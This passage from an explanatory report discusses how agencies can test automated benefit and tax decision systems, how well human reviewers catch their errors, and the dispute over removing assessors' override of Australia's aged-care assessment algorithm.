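Checking a handful of the computer's fraud findings would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 85 percent of them were wrong, as the later review found, the chance that five picked at random would all be correct is less than 1 in 10,000.

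The last test is a capped pilot, in which the system makes real decisions about a limited number of people. Before the pilot starts, the agency sets the cap, the end date and the conditions for stopping. It chooses people at random from everyone the system will eventually cover. MiDAS's fraud findings affected 49,910 people in 22 months. With a cap of 500, the same faults would have harmed about 1 percent as many people.

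A pilot is the first test that shows whether people receive the letters, understand them and reply in time. An official can make the pilot safer by confirming each adverse decision before it takes effect, but the results then show how the system and the official perform together, so they don't justify removing the official afterwards.

A short pilot can also miss harm that appears later. Cahoo's fraud finding came more than a year after her questionnaire, so a three-month pilot that began with the questionnaire would have missed it. An agency should follow each case until the payment deadlines have passed and any appeals have ended, and wait for those results before expanding the system's use.

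### How many cases are enough

Suppose experts check a random sample of a system's decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one random decision is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5 percent:

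```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So if *n* random cases contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

If the system makes no errors in 3,000 test cases, the agency can say that the error rate is below 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. In the tax experiment described earlier, GPT-6's first program got all 51 returns for 2024 right. Even if those had been a random sample of real returns, the result would only have shown that the error rate was below about 6 percent, or one return in 17.

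The figures are much weaker for small groups. In the earlier example of 200,000 households, 5,000 have a working child whose wages would change the allowance if the program counted them. A random sample of 3,000 households would include about 75 of these. If all 75 decisions are correct, the error rate for this group is below 4 percent, so up to 200 of the 5,000 decisions could still be wrong. The illustrative standard for Anna's allowance permits wrong adverse decisions for at most 1 percent of entitled households in any listed group, so the agency would need about 300 cases from each group, all decided correctly.

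If the agency requires a sample with no errors, it may reject a good system. The same standard allows the program to refuse, cut off or underpay 0.5 percent of entitled households. A sample of 600 cases with no errors would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below that limit, but a program with a true rate of 0.3 percent has only about one chance in six of handling 600 cases without an error. A larger sample can allow a few errors. For example, eight or fewer errors in 3,000 cases would also show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.5 percent, and the same program would pass that test nearly half the time. The agency should choose the sample size and the number of permitted errors before it sees any results.

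The calculation is valid only if every real case had the same chance of selection, so it doesn't work for cases picked by hand. A tester who chooses 3,000 households but never thinks of working teenagers will miss the program's errors in households that have them, however many there are. Computer-generated cases have the same limitation. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues' tool starts from one invented taxpayer and requires 90 passes in a row before it accepts that at least 95 percent of variations on that taxpayer would pass. This tests the variations strictly but gives no error rate for real taxpayers.

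Testers still need hand-picked cases because a random sample can miss rare circumstances. If a fault affects one household in 4,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 47 percent chance of including no affected households. A tester who thinks of the circumstance that triggers the fault can find it with a single case.

The limit also depends on how many errors the reviewers miss. If they miss half, finding no errors in a sample of *n* decisions supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

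### The approval file

Someone then has to decide whether to release the system, using a file that another person could check. For Anna's housing allowance, the file would contain:

- a signed legal opinion that identifies the power to automate and approves the interpretation behind each rule, including the rules for deadlines, letters and penalties
- the data findings, with the meaning of each field, its known gaps and the groups those gaps affect
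- the test results for each limit in the written standard, with the number of cases, how the testers chose them and the highest error rate the results still allow
- a list of known failures, with the people each one could affect and what will happen to their cases
- the name of the person who owns the system and has the power to switch it off
- a stop rule, such as suspending all refusals if experts find four wrong ones in a weekly random sample of 50.

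With that stop rule, a program exactly at the standard's limit of 2 percent wrong refusals would trigger a false alarm about once a year. That seems acceptable in exchange for catching a much worse program quickly.

A second ruling in the Michigan litigation, also called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, suggests how much a file like this could have revealed. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency did not follow his advice. The record doesn't make clear which director he told. He also said he hadn't reviewed whether some of the forms were legally sufficient, or whether the agency could lawfully spread people's income over several weeks. A manager responsible for the forms couldn't recall any discussion of whether they gave people a fair process. If release had required a signed legal opinion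 on these matters, the director would have had to answer Geskey's objections or find another lawyer willing to approve the rules.

The people who supply the evidence need some independence from the people who want the system launched. Whoever writes the answer key should not have written the code. The supplier can run its own tests, but the agency also needs testers whom neither the supplier nor the project manager employs or pays. The lawyer should report to somebody outside the project. The person who approves the release should not be responsible for meeting the launch date, but must have the authority to postpone it. A small agency without enough staff for this could exchange testers with another agency.

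Michigan hired a consultancy, CSG, to provide "independent oversight" of the project. But CSG had also advised the agency on its fraud policy and was responsible for keeping the project on schedule. A firm with those duties has reasons to overlook a problem that would delay the launch. CSG did recommend that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions, but the agency automated them anyway.

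### Changes that need fresh approval

Approval applies only to the tested system. HMRC relied on pilot results for its Child Benefit rollout, but it had changed the process since the pilot, and each change made those results less relevant.

New approval makes sense for any change that could alter a person's result or chance to respond. This includes an amendment to the law, a new data source, a different way of matching records, a new version of a language model, or a shorter deadline. It also includes removing an official from the process or applying the system to people the pilot left out. A large increase in volume needs approval too, because staff who can answer 50 calls a week may not be able to answer 5,000.

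Approving a change to the system may require repeating only some of the checks. If parliament lowers the allowance from 80 to 75 percent of rent, the lawyer approves the new rule and the testers rerun all the stored cases. They also run the old and new versions on the same random sample of real cases and explain every difference in the results. If a household's allowance changes for any reason other than the new percentage, there is a mistake. Correcting a spelling error in a letter needs only the routine tests.

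Even small updates need those tests, as OpenTaxSolver's 2020 version shows. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* also recommends that the Dutch probation service verify its software again after every change to the algorithms.

Waiting for approval of an urgent repair can prolong the harm, so the owner should be able to stop decisions immediately or send them to officials without asking anyone. A repair that restarts adverse decisions can wait for approval.

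### Publishing the evidence and requiring outside approval

If an agency publishes its rules and test results, people outside it can find mistakes that its own staff missed. Because the code for both programs was public, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues could test OpenTaxSolver, and the Catala team found a missing exemption in the French benefits simulator. Publication also helps a claimant's lawyer see whether a client's problem affects thousands of others.

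Publishing only part of the system has limited value. OXREC's formula was public, and the law professor Gijs van Dijck used published information in 2020 to argue that OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. But the swapped formulas were in the probation service's software, so outsiders couldn't find them by reading the correct formula in a scientific journal.

Agencies have good reasons to keep some material private. Test files may identify claimants, and details of a security check can help an attacker. People who know exactly which discrepancies trigger a fraud investigation may learn to avoid them. Suppliers may also refuse to sell software if they have to publish the code. These reasons apply to some parts of a system more than others. The rules for calculating Anna's allowance come from a public Act, so publishing them gives a dishonest claimant little help. An agency can publish those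 rules along with its error rates, known failures and letters. It can show its fraud indicators and its supplier's code to an auditor in confidence.

Requiring an outside body to approve a system before use would go further. Michigan's experience is a good reason to do so. The US Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations, and in November it formally found that the practice had broken federal regulations. The agency's director replied that her staff could find no such limit. If the agency had needed the department's approval in 2013, the two would have had this disagreement before anyone received a penalty.

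Lawsuits are a poor substitute for testing before release because they take so long and may fail for reasons unrelated to whether the system works. Bauserman's case began in 2015, and the settlement payments were due in 2024. In a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown a breach of any clearly established law.

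Opponents can point out that outside approval adds delay, which also harms people waiting for benefits. A regulator may know less about the benefit than the agency does, and may approve the system based on extensive paperwork without running the software. Officials may then treat the approval as proof that the system is safe and look less carefully for faults. OXREC's developers were outside experts, and their validation didn't prevent the programmers' mistakes. If every correction needs a regulator's permission, known errors may take longer to fix.

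Approval by an outside body is most worthwhile for fully automated decisions that can cause serious harm, such as fraud penalties, the recovery of large debts or the loss of a person's main income. The outside body should have access to the running system and enter cases it chooses itself. For decisions that only grant small benefits, independent testers inside government and published results should usually be enough.

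## How well people catch a system's mistakes

However carefully an agency tests a system, some errors will remain. Many agencies plan to catch them by having an official check each decision before it takes effect, so they need to know how often officials notice that a result is wrong.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to act on wrong advice and overlook problems the machine failed to flag. An official might sign a wrong refusal because the program recommended it, or leave a file unopened because the program gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct advice.

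The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An agency will probably get fewer corrections if its form lets officials accept a result with one click but requires a written reason for changing it.

People can also trust simple rule-based software too much. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a program that advises Dutch caseworkers. In one hypothetical scenario, a check against government records fails, and the caseworker approves the result anyway because she thinks the program simply "implements the law". The official who pressed "recalculate" on Anna Berg's appeal made much the same mistake.

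### What a reviewer needs

Anna was refused in December, when the wage register showed two months' pay in one month. An official with two minutes and only the program's figures will find that the arithmetic is right and confirm the refusal. To catch the mistake, the official needs information that the program lacked, such as Anna's payslips, and time to check more than the calculation. She needs enough skill to know that the Act counts pay in the month when Anna earned it. She also needs the authority to change the result and a manager who won't hold the change against her.

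*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates privacy in EU institutions, discusses twelve mistaken assumptions that agencies often make. Agencies assume that a system will only meet conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. They assume that its output doesn't influence a reviewer's judgement, that a decision isn't automated if somebody supervises it, and that a person and a machine do better together. They also assume that reviewers have the authority and the tools to override a result, that explanations help them, and that review makes up for a weak system. Finally, they assume that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want to protect the people affected.

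Several of these assumptions proved false in Polish job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS also reports that many Robodebt staff processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

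According to research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), time pressure and complex tasks may increase people's reliance on software, while having to answer to others reduces automation bias. So reviewers should expect to explain their decisions whether or not they agree with the program, because agreeing becomes the safer choice if they have to explain only their disagreements.

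Explanations from the software are a less reliable remedy, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

People may catch more of an AI's mistakes when they see evidence for and against the options instead of an explanation of the AI's answer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to choose the legal provision that applied to a report of illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, those given this "evaluative" help chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than those given an ordinary explanation.

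### Experiments with caseworkers, law students and officials

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured how much bad advice can hurt caseworkers' answers. They gave 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and chose how many would be wrong.

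| Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

On the questions the control group found easiest, wrong suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. But caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, they scored 22 percent without suggestions and 65 percent with suggestions that were always right. Anyone who copied the best chatbots' answers would have scored at least 96 percent, 20 points more than the caseworkers who also used their own judgement.

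These caseworkers help people apply for many different programs, while government officials usually specialise in a few. The researchers also chose difficult questions. Specialists would probably score higher without advice and reject good advice less often, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from combining people and software. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt claim, a court can order payment by default after checking the creditor's documents. The researchers had 66 law students check such claims, some with an AI assistant that quoted relevant passages from the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about 26 percent less time.

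Students alone were right about 88 percent of the time, averaged over the seven legal requirements they checked, compared with 93 percent for the assistant alone and 94 percent for students with the assistant. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. The one-point difference between the assistant alone and students with the assistant could be due to chance.

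The students' most common serious mistake was to reject a valid claim. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect serious enough to rule out a default judgment. Unaided students caught eight of these defects but wrongly rejected the claim in about 35 of the other 193 reviews. Students with the assistant caught nine and wrongly rejected about 17. These rejections hurt creditors, but the same mistake in a benefits office could cost people money they are owed.

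Court staff may do worse than the students, who had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, because staff attorneys at the Los Angeles court have only about four minutes. Worledge and colleagues examined more than 90 randomly chosen requests, none of which the court had rejected, and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

People can distrust software and still let it change their decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had no AI, while others had recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

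Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They followed neither very closely, though most would have earned more if they had, and the researchers saw this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet participants with the discriminatory AI favoured men, while those without an AI favoured women. Reviewers who often disagree with a system may therefore still let its faults affect their decisions. Earlier research that Gaudeul and colleagues discuss also suggests that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe.

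Few researchers have watched officials use such systems at work. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of child maltreatment and decided which to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being removed from home within two years.

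The researchers found only two instances in which caseworkers changed a decision in response to a high score. Caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the family's history or missed the context. This is good evidence that officials don't always defer to a machine. But the recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, and the study doesn't show whether the caseworkers or the scores were right.

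The choice of participants may explain some of the conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks like those in their own jobs, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. Many of the others asked online workers to make unfamiliar judgements, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. An agency's officials may not behave like these online workers, but after two thousand files they may also be less attentive than experts in an experiment.

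Michigan's fraud cases suggest that human involvement can help but still leave many errors. The agency later reversed 44 percent of the findings in cases an investigator had handled, about half the rate for cases the computer decided alone. The investigators may have had different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure their contribution exactly.

### Ten reviewers and 2,000 cases

Suppose an agency's program produces 2,000 decisions a day, and the agency has ten reviewers who each work seven hours a day. To check every decision, they could spend only 2.1 minutes on each case. The research assistants who checked the Los Angeles files for Worledge and colleagues took an average of 14.1 minutes. At that pace, ten people could check about 300 cases a day, and checking all 2,000 would take 67 people.

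Suppose 60 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong. The reviewers catch 40 percent of these, or 24, and miss 36. They also wrongly change 1 percent of the 1,940 correct decisions, which adds about 19 new errors. After 70 hours of work, about 55 decisions are still wrong, only about five fewer than before the review.

In general, let *w* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *h* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

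```
c × w  >  h × (1 − w)
```

Human reviewers can add more errors than they remove when a program is already accurate. Reviewers who correct 40 percent of wrong decisions and mistakenly overturn 1 percent of correct ones help slightly if the program is wrong 3 percent of the time, because they fix 1.2 percent of all cases and introduce errors in 0.97 percent. If the agency improves the program so that only 20 of 2,000 decisions are wrong, the same reviewers catch eight of those errors and add about 20 new ones, leaving 32.

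Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. The table compares several ways to catch the original 60 errors. The two with a second reviewer need 20 people, and their figures are based on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. In the last arrangement, the ten reviewers check only the 400 riskiest cases, for 10.5 minutes each. Its figures are based on the assumptions that those cases contain 40 of the errors, that reviewers catch 70 percent of them with the extra time, and that they still wrongly change 1 percent of the correct decisions they check.

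| Arrangement | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| One reviewer | 36.0 | 19.4 | 55.4 |
| Two reviewers, either can change the result | 21.6 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to a change | 50.4 | 0.2 | 50.6 |
| One reviewer, 400 riskiest cases only | 32.0 | 3.6 | 35.6 |

Selecting cases for review works best in this example, but nobody checks the other 1,600 cases, which contain 20 errors. If the program doesn't treat working teenagers as a likely source of errors, it may put all their households in the unchecked group. The agency should therefore also check a random sample of the supposedly safe cases.

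The totals also give every error the same weight, although we assumed earlier that a wrong adverse decision does four times as much harm as a wrong favourable one. If the program's 60 errors are all wrong refusals and the reviewers' 19 are all wrong payments, having one reviewer per case reduces the harm from 240 units to about 163. If the program wrongly pays 60 people and the reviewers wrongly refuse 19, the harm rises from 60 units to about 114.

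The number of wrong decisions left after review depends on the catch rate. Agencies rarely know this rate, so they could justify almost any staffing plan by assuming a convenient figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI that flags possible errors in food-assistance cases, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they review. At that rate, with one reviewer per case, only about 31 wrong decisions would remain in the example. Reviewers may well do better when software points to a specific problem than when they search a whole file, but the simulation doesn't test this.

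### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan objects to making this kind of review a condition for using algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so adding a person can make an otherwise restricted system permissible.

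According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Green argues that because the policies assume people can, agencies may adopt faulty algorithms with a false sense of security. The agency and its supplier can then blame the official who approved a bad result, even though she had little chance of noticing the mistake.

Instead of relying on this assumption, Green would require institutional approval. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any planned human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after a democratic process approved it. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy would be rejected, even if an official checked its output. Green doesn't want to ban government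 algorithms or let them run unsupervised.

The best answer to Green is that reviewers do more than catch errors, so they could be worth having even if they catch few. A reviewer can learn things that aren't in any register, as the Douglas County caseworkers did when they discussed a family's circumstances. A person who doesn't fit the rules needs somebody with the power to make an exception, and someone who loses their income can reasonably want an official to answer for it. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as preventing discrimination.

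These are good reasons for an official to decide whether to waive Anna's 900-euro debt, but much weaker reasons for someone to approve her monthly calculation in 2.1 minutes. In that time the official won't speak to Anna or learn anything new, and won't be able to defend the result later. The money spent on these approvals might do more good paying for officials whom claimants can reach and who have time to reconsider a case.

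Green accepts much of this reply, since he agrees that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical or contextual analysis. The remaining dispute is mainly about evidence. Critics can fairly say that he sets a higher standard for new systems than agencies apply to officials working alone, who also make many mistakes, which is a reason to measure both. An agency that says its reviewers make a system safe should be able to show how many errors they catch. If it values reviewers because they listen to people and make exceptions, it should show that people can reach them and that they sometimes make exceptions.

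### Testing reviewers before relying on them

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that child-welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It also describes an experiment in which people never learned to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. An agency can't tell in advance which group its own staff will resemble.

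The rate at which reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they catch its mistakes. According to the EDPS, an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That might show automation bias, or the system might usually be right. In the example above, perfect reviewers would agree with the program in 97.0 percent of cases, and the reviewers who leave 55 errors agree with it in 97.8 percent.

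Planted errors are a better test. Airports use Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray scans at unpredictable times. Screeners learn at once whether they caught them. A benefits agency could do the same with files whose correct outcome it already knows. Some should contain an error caused by a coded rule that differs from the Act, and others a misleading register entry, a missing letter, or a blank that the program has read as zero. The agency has to remove these files before they can produce a real payment or notice.

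If the agency adds 20 planted errors a day to the 2,000 cases, it will have 100 after five days, and review will take 42 minutes longer each day. If reviewers catch 40 of the 100, the true catch rate for errors like these is probably between 30 and 50 percent. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the agency should plant copies of mistakes it has found. It should also keep planted errors rare, because people pay less attention when errors are rare, so a test with many errors would make reviewers look more alert than they normally are.

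The agency must also count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, because a reviewer who rejected every decision would catch all the planted errors. It can have experts re-decide a random sample of the cases that reviewers changed, without telling the experts which result came from the program. It can also add files with correct decisions to the reviewers' work. By the earlier rule of thumb, a reviewer has to leave all of about 300 such files unchanged before the agency can say that she wrongly changes fewer than 1 percent. The agency should keep the results for refusals and awards separate, since a mistaken change does more harm in one direction than in the other.

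To find out why reviewers miss errors, the agency can ask them to decide a sample of cases before they see the program's result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this design for an identification task in which participants gave an answer, saw advice and could then change their answer. The study counted it as automation bias when someone switched to follow wrong advice. The rate was 9.0 percent in the general public and 3.9 percent at West Point, the US military academy.

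Suppose a benefits agency tests its reviewers on 100 cases that the program got wrong. The reviewers get 80 right on their own, but only 50 after seeing the program's result. They lacked the skill or information to get 20 cases right, and in another 30 they gave up a correct answer after seeing the program's. Better training or fuller files might help with the 20. For the 30, the agency could hide the program's result until the reviewer has recorded an answer. That takes longer, so it may be practical only for refusals and other serious decisions. Letting reviewers see the system fail during training can also help, since research cited by the EDPS found less automation bias among people who had seen this.

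*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that, once review begins, the agency can look for approvals too fast to be real checks. A reviewer who approves a 55-page file in 20 seconds hasn't read it. The cause may be her workload, so punishing her could teach her to leave the file open longer. If nearly every reviewer misses the same planted error, such as a 16-year-old's wages wrongly counted in the household income, the agency should add an automatic check for it instead of asking people to try harder.

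## Keeping human control when no one reviews each case

People can still control a fully automated system by setting its limits, taking over some of its cases, and changing or stopping what it does. These controls catch different errors, so an agency needs several of them.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Officials set the rules and limits | Problems somebody foresaw, such as an allowance that halves in a month | Officials' own misreadings of the law, and circumstances nobody thought of |
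| The program refers cases to officials | Cases with a visible sign of trouble, such as a missing rent figure | Wrong results that look ordinary |
| Experts re-decide a random sample | Common errors, including ones nobody suspected | Most rare errors |
| A claimant can reach a person | Facts the program never had | Errors that people don't notice or don't dispute |
| An official can override a result | Cases that the rules don't fit | Cases that no official looks at |
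| A named person can stop the system | Further harm from a known fault | Undiscovered faults, and harm already done |

Anna Berg's two wrong decisions show why one control is not enough. When the program counted her son's wages and awarded her 310 euros, the result looked normal and no register was missing. She may not know that the Act ignores his earnings, in which case she has no reason to call anyone. The best way to find this error is to re-decide a random sample of cases. In the earlier example, the error affected 2.5 percent of households, so a random sample of 100 would include at least one affected household 92 percent of the time.

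With the December refusal, by contrast, Anna knows at once that something is wrong, and her payslips prove it, so she mainly needs an official who will look at them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report prompted by one man's complaint, argues that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions.

Repeating the random sample improves the chance of finding rare errors. If a fault affects one household in 4,000, a sample of 100 households has a 2.5 percent chance of including an affected household. Taking a new sample every week for a year raises the chance to 73 percent, though by then many people may have lost money.

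### How German tax returns reach an official

German tax law combines several of these controls. Since 2017, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code has let tax offices assess tax entirely by computer, using the return and data they already hold, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

Section 88(5) lets tax authorities use risk-management software to choose which returns need closer examination. Officials must examine the returns the software flags and a sufficient number that it selects at random. They must also be able to choose other returns themselves, and the authorities must regularly review how well the software works.

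Taxpayers can also involve an official by filling in the designated text field, which section 150(7) requires in any return that a computer may assess alone.

Suppose a nurse normally claims 900 euros in work expenses but this year claims 6,000 euros for a course. A filter that compares returns with earlier years might flag hers for an official to review. She can also write in the designated field that she considers the course a work expense, although the tax office usually takes a different view. An official then has to consider her argument, which a program that receives only the amount could not do. If nothing sends her return to an official, the computer issues the assessment. She then has a month to object, and if she does, the tax office must re-examine the whole case.

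The arrangement has gaps. The authorities must not publish details of the filters if doing so could endanger lawful and equal taxation, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the filters are designed to detect overpayments as carefully as underpayments. Random checks can find both, but the Code does not say how many are "sufficient". The text field helps only taxpayers who realise that their case is unusual, and it takes up officials' time when people use it to give information the form already asks for.

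A benefits agency could easily copy the text field. But the field protects people only if the official who reads the entry has the power to change the decision, and officials in Australian aged care lost that power.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

An older Australian who wants government-funded help at home first speaks to a trained assessor, who enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. The funding algorithm considers what the person can do, how well they are coping with their current support, and "compounding factors" that make their needs more complex, according to papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Assessors can also write notes, but the funding algorithm doesn't use them. Officials told a Senate hearing that the notes help the assessor write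 a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding, The Medical Republic reported.

Assessors lost the power to override ongoing home-support classifications on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home program took effect. Earlier guidance had promised them that power, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The department published the revised manual the day before the change. Assessors could still recommend residential care or certain short-term programs instead of the tool's result, but they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department said this was because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow a different classification.

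This makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. If the law prescribes the formula, a result can be lawful and still give somebody far too little care. Internal reviewers can correct a wrong answer in the assessment, but they can't correct the formula if they must apply it themselves. Outsiders could not check the whole formula against the Rules, because the Rules did not contain the regression equations for the compounding factors.

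Prototyping of the tool began in 2020, and in 2022 assessors tried it on actors playing older people, with an override available. A trial in 2023 collected 22,002 real assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data, mainly to help build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. The consultants thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding. The scope of their review did not include whether it could replace a human decision-maker. They also found that assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

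### Why the government removed the override

The government's main argument is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the hearing that people with similar needs had received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 percent of home-care packages at the highest level, but up to 60 percent in some jurisdictions. He also cited the 4 billion dollars that had built up unspent in the old program as a sign that some people had received more funding than they needed.

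Those figures suggest a problem but don't measure it precisely. People in one region may be frailer than those in another, and a person may leave money unspent because no local provider has staff available. A fair comparison would have several assessors judge the same people.

Aged Care Minister Sam Rae also told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. Assessors use their clinical judgement when they answer the tool's questions. Another official, Julia Atkinson, said the person who formally makes the decision checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. That check can catch a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs, but it can't help someone whose main problem isn't covered by any of the questions.

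The department also blamed wrong results on what assessors entered. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that this "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Her objection is reasonable because the department held assessors responsible for a result they had no power to correct.

### Complaints and reviews

Much of the criticism concerned people with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body. According to Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged-care spokesperson, some patients were told they needed less care as their condition worsened. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. One Queensland provider said the system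 rejected 37 percent of its requests for a higher level of care, compared with almost none before November 2025. Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, so their complaints justify an investigation but can't establish an error rate.

Requests for review also rose, from 170 in the whole of 2024–25 to 989 between November 2025 and early June 2026, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Publicity and a new program with new rules may explain some of the increase.

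At the earlier Senate hearing, officials reported that 24 of 181 completed reviews had changed the decision, or 13 percent. By early June, the department had completed 606 reviews, of which it had:

- changed or set aside 132 decisions
- confirmed 92
- recorded 215 requests as withdrawn
- found 102 without legal standing.

The remaining 65 don't appear in the breakdown. The 132 changes are 22 percent of all completed reviews, but 59 percent of the 224 in which the department either confirmed or changed the decision. As with appeals, neither figure is an error rate or separates wrong answers from faults in the algorithm.

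The government treated the small number of reviews as evidence that the tool worked well. Critics answered that older people and their families found the review process difficult and unfamiliar. People have 28 days to make a written request, which can be hard for someone ill enough to need help at home.

### The bill and the investigations

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and effective reviews, and warned that a tool can produce unequal results even if it doesn't explicitly consider age or other protected characteristics. In early June, Rae announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. He was also dissatisfied with how the tool set priorities and had asked his department for findings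 within three months.

That month Ruston introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill. It would let qualified assessors change results they judged inaccurate and require decision notices to explain how the tool and professional judgement contributed to the decision. People assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed their result was wrong would have a right to reassessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July with support from the opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026).

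Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the governing Labor Party voted against it and Rae promised a mechanism of his own. The government then added an escalation route for complex cases in which the funding doesn't seem to match a person's needs. Assessors can change the information that goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the route sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and clearer ways to appeal.

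The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accuses Labor, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, of blocking the bill there. The law still did not include the override on 26 October, when the Ombudsman published the investigation's findings.

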